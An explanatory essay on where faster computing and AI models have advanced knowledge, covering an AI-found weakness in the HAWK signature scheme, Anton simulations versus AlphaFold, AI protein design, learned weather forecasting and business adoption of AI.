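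In physics, even the problem may be unclear. Vishnu Jejjala, a physicist at the University of the Witwatersrand, pointed out that the Yang–Mills problem had a fixed goal, a known strategy and a way to check each line. The search for a theory that combines quantum mechanics with gravity has none of these. His colleague Kevin Goldstein called the lack of experiments the biggest obstacle, because physicists can't easily reach the energies at which such a theory would matter (both interviews are in HeadTopics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*).

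The mathematics of nuclear fusion is an intermediate case. In the autumn of 2026, researchers used Google's Gemini 4 Argon to look for exact solutions to equations for the magnetic fields that hold hot fuel in a reactor. TechRadar's *AI just found new solutions for magnetic fields in fusion reactors* (2026) reported that they had promising candidates within hours. Engineers can use the solutions to test the programs that simulate reactors, but finding out whether a reactor produces cheap electricity requires building one.

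### Breaking a signature scheme

HAWK was a method for signing digital documents so that even a quantum computer could not forge the signature. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved its key strength. The company's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

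Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles an attacker's work. Breaking a key with 128 bits of strength takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Halving the strength to 64 bits reduces this to 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion times fewer. Computers that double in speed every two years would need 128 years to give an attacker the same advantage.

Running the old attacks on faster machines would therefore have been hopeless. The attack needed a new method, but that method also came from computing, after a model tried out ideas for 60 hours. The researcher kept pushing the model, telling it in one prompt, which Willison quotes, to look for hard findings and not for "low hanging fruit".

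The result was also useful immediately. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, before anyone had deployed it. They could check the attack by calculation, and one flaw was enough reason to withdraw. Showing that a replacement is safe will take much longer, because failed attacks can't prove that no better attack exists.

### Simulating proteins and learning from measured ones

A protein is a chain of small molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a complicated shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Computers can predict this shape either by simulating the physics of folding or by learning from proteins whose shapes biologists have measured.

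The computer scientist David Shaw chose simulation and designed a special-purpose machine for it called Anton, which began work in 2008. A simulation calculates the forces on every atom, moves the atoms slightly and repeats. Each step covers about 2.5 millionths of a billionth of a second, so simulating a thousandth of a second takes 400 billion steps. The steps have to be done in order, so buying more ordinary computers helps only up to a point. Anton's chips do almost nothing but this calculation, and they exchange results very quickly.

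In *Atomic-Level Characterization of the Structural Dynamics of Proteins*, Shaw and colleagues (2010) simulated a thousandth of a second of a small protein's motion, about 100 times longer than anyone had before. In *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold*, Lindorff-Larsen, Piana and colleagues (2011) simulated twelve small proteins, which folded into almost the same shapes that biologists had measured in the laboratory.

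Anton's simulations are one of the clearest cases of speed producing knowledge, because they let researchers watch events that no instrument could show in such detail. But the twelve proteins had at most 80 amino acids and folded unusually fast. Many proteins have several hundred amino acids and can take seconds or longer to fold. Simulating one second takes 1,000 times as many steps as Anton's record run, and each step is slower when there are more atoms. The results also depend on how accurately the formulas describe the forces, and extra speed can't improve that accuracy.

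AlphaFold took the other approach. Google DeepMind trained its second version on about 170,000 measured structures, along with the amino acid sequences of many related proteins. In a blind test in 2020, its median score was 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements. It could predict a structure in minutes or hours without simulating the folding. DeepMind said the training used roughly as much computing as 100 to 200 graphics processors running for a few weeks, a small amount by the standards of later AI models.

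AlphaFold could not have learned without measured protein structures, which took biologists about 50 years to collect. The public archive that holds them opened in 1971 with seven structures, and the lack of data was the main limit for several decades. From 2018 to 2020, the main limit was the method. The first AlphaFold had nearly as many structures to learn from in 2018 as the second version had two years later, but it scored just under 60 on the hardest proteins, compared with 87 for the second.

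Anton and AlphaFold also provide different information. AlphaFold usually predicts a single still shape, while a simulation shows how a protein moves and folds, which matters when a drug has to fit into a pocket that opens only briefly. A biologist can get the shape of an ordinary protein from AlphaFold with hardly any computing, but may still need a machine like Anton to learn how the protein moves.

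### Designing new proteins

A newly designed protein is harder to check, because biologists have no measured structure to compare it with. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. The proteins were meant to attach to chosen targets, as many drugs do. Specialized biology models helped supply sequences and choose which designs to test.

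In laboratory tests, protein designs based on GPT-6.2's work showed evidence of binding across five targets, and about 11 percent of the designs bound, as UA.News reported in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*. If each design independently has an 11 percent chance of binding, a laboratory must make 26 to be 95 percent sure of at least one that binds. At 22 percent it would need 13, and at 1 percent about 300.

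Better predictions can therefore save a lot of laboratory work. A group that can make 26 proteins at a time may need only one round of tests where it once needed ten. But it still needs that round, because the model's predictions don't show which designs are among the 11 percent.

Binding is also only an early step towards a medicine. Even an excellent first design must still go through slow tests in living cells and patients.

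### Weather models that learn from the past

A traditional weather model calculates how air, heat and moisture move between the blocks of a grid, in steps of a few minutes. A learned model has no equations for the weather. Developers train it on decades of past weather data until it can predict how the atmosphere will look some hours later. Each prediction then becomes the starting point for the next.

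GenCast, a Google DeepMind model, forecasts the weather 15 days ahead in 12-hour steps. In *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (2025), Price and colleagues found it more accurate on 97 percent of 1,320 measures than the leading physical system, which belongs to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). GenCast needed about eight minutes per forecast on one of Google's AI chips, whereas the physical system takes hours on a supercomputer.

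Weather agencies now use such models every day. ECMWF put one into regular service in February 2025 and reported that it outperformed the agency's physical model by up to 20 percent and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. The US weather agency followed in December 2025 with a model that uses 0.3 percent of the computing of its physical counterpart. The US agency's computing power used to grow by about half each year. At that rate, an equal saving from better hardware would have taken about 14 years.

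The historical returns to computing in weather forecasting applied only to physical models. Learned models take less computing to run, but that saving leaves out the computing used to train them and, more importantly, the work that went into the training data.

Most learned weather models train on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of the weather since 1940. GenCast, for example, trained on 40 years of it. Stations, ships, balloons and satellites have never measured the whole atmosphere, so ECMWF uses a physical model to fill the gaps between observations. Physical simulation also helps prepare the starting conditions for each new forecast from the latest measurements. If weather agencies stopped launching balloons and satellites, both learned and physical models would soon start from a poor estimate of the current weather.

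Some researchers are trying to remove the physical model from daily forecasting. *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* (Allen, Markou and colleagues, 2025) described Aardvark, which goes directly from raw observations to a forecast. It beat the main US physical model on many measures while using a fraction of the usual observations. But its developers trained it on ERA5, so it still depended on earlier simulations.

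Learned models have more trouble with weather unlike anything in their training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, 2025) removed all strong hurricanes from a model's training data, and the model then forecast weaker storms in place of the strongest ones. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean's data, the model could apply what it had learned from the other oceans. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that ECMWF's physical model forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than leading learned models did.

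These failures matter because people most need accurate warnings in extreme weather. A physical model can calculate a storm stronger than any on record because its equations still apply. For now, weather agencies have good reason to run both kinds of model. Better methods have relieved the shortage of computing for ordinary forecasts. The main limits are now the observations and the small number of extreme events to learn from.

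### Use in business

Businesses can buy the same kinds of models that design proteins and prove theorems, often for a few dollars per task. Yet only about a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. Much of what these firms produce is text or code, which a model can write and an employee can often check quickly.

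Surveys of employees give higher figures, partly because they count occasional use. In the third quarter of 2026, 53 percent of US employees told Gallup that they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent said they used it every day.

Fewer companies have seen AI affect their profits. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as in the previous survey, although AI models had become much more capable in the meantime. The figure doesn't measure the size of the effect, so companies that already benefited may have gained more. But if a lack of capability had been the main obstacle for the other 63 percent, better models should have raised the share.

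So far, building data centers has affected the economy more visibly than using them. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that construction had raised US output by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent including the extra spending by people whose shares had risen in value. The effect is small for such a large investment boom because most of the money is spent on imported equipment.

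Furman called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". Earlier computers raised productivity only after a delay, and most businesses have had capable AI agents for a year or two at most. The present figures are consistent with a similar delay, or with AI saving most companies very little.
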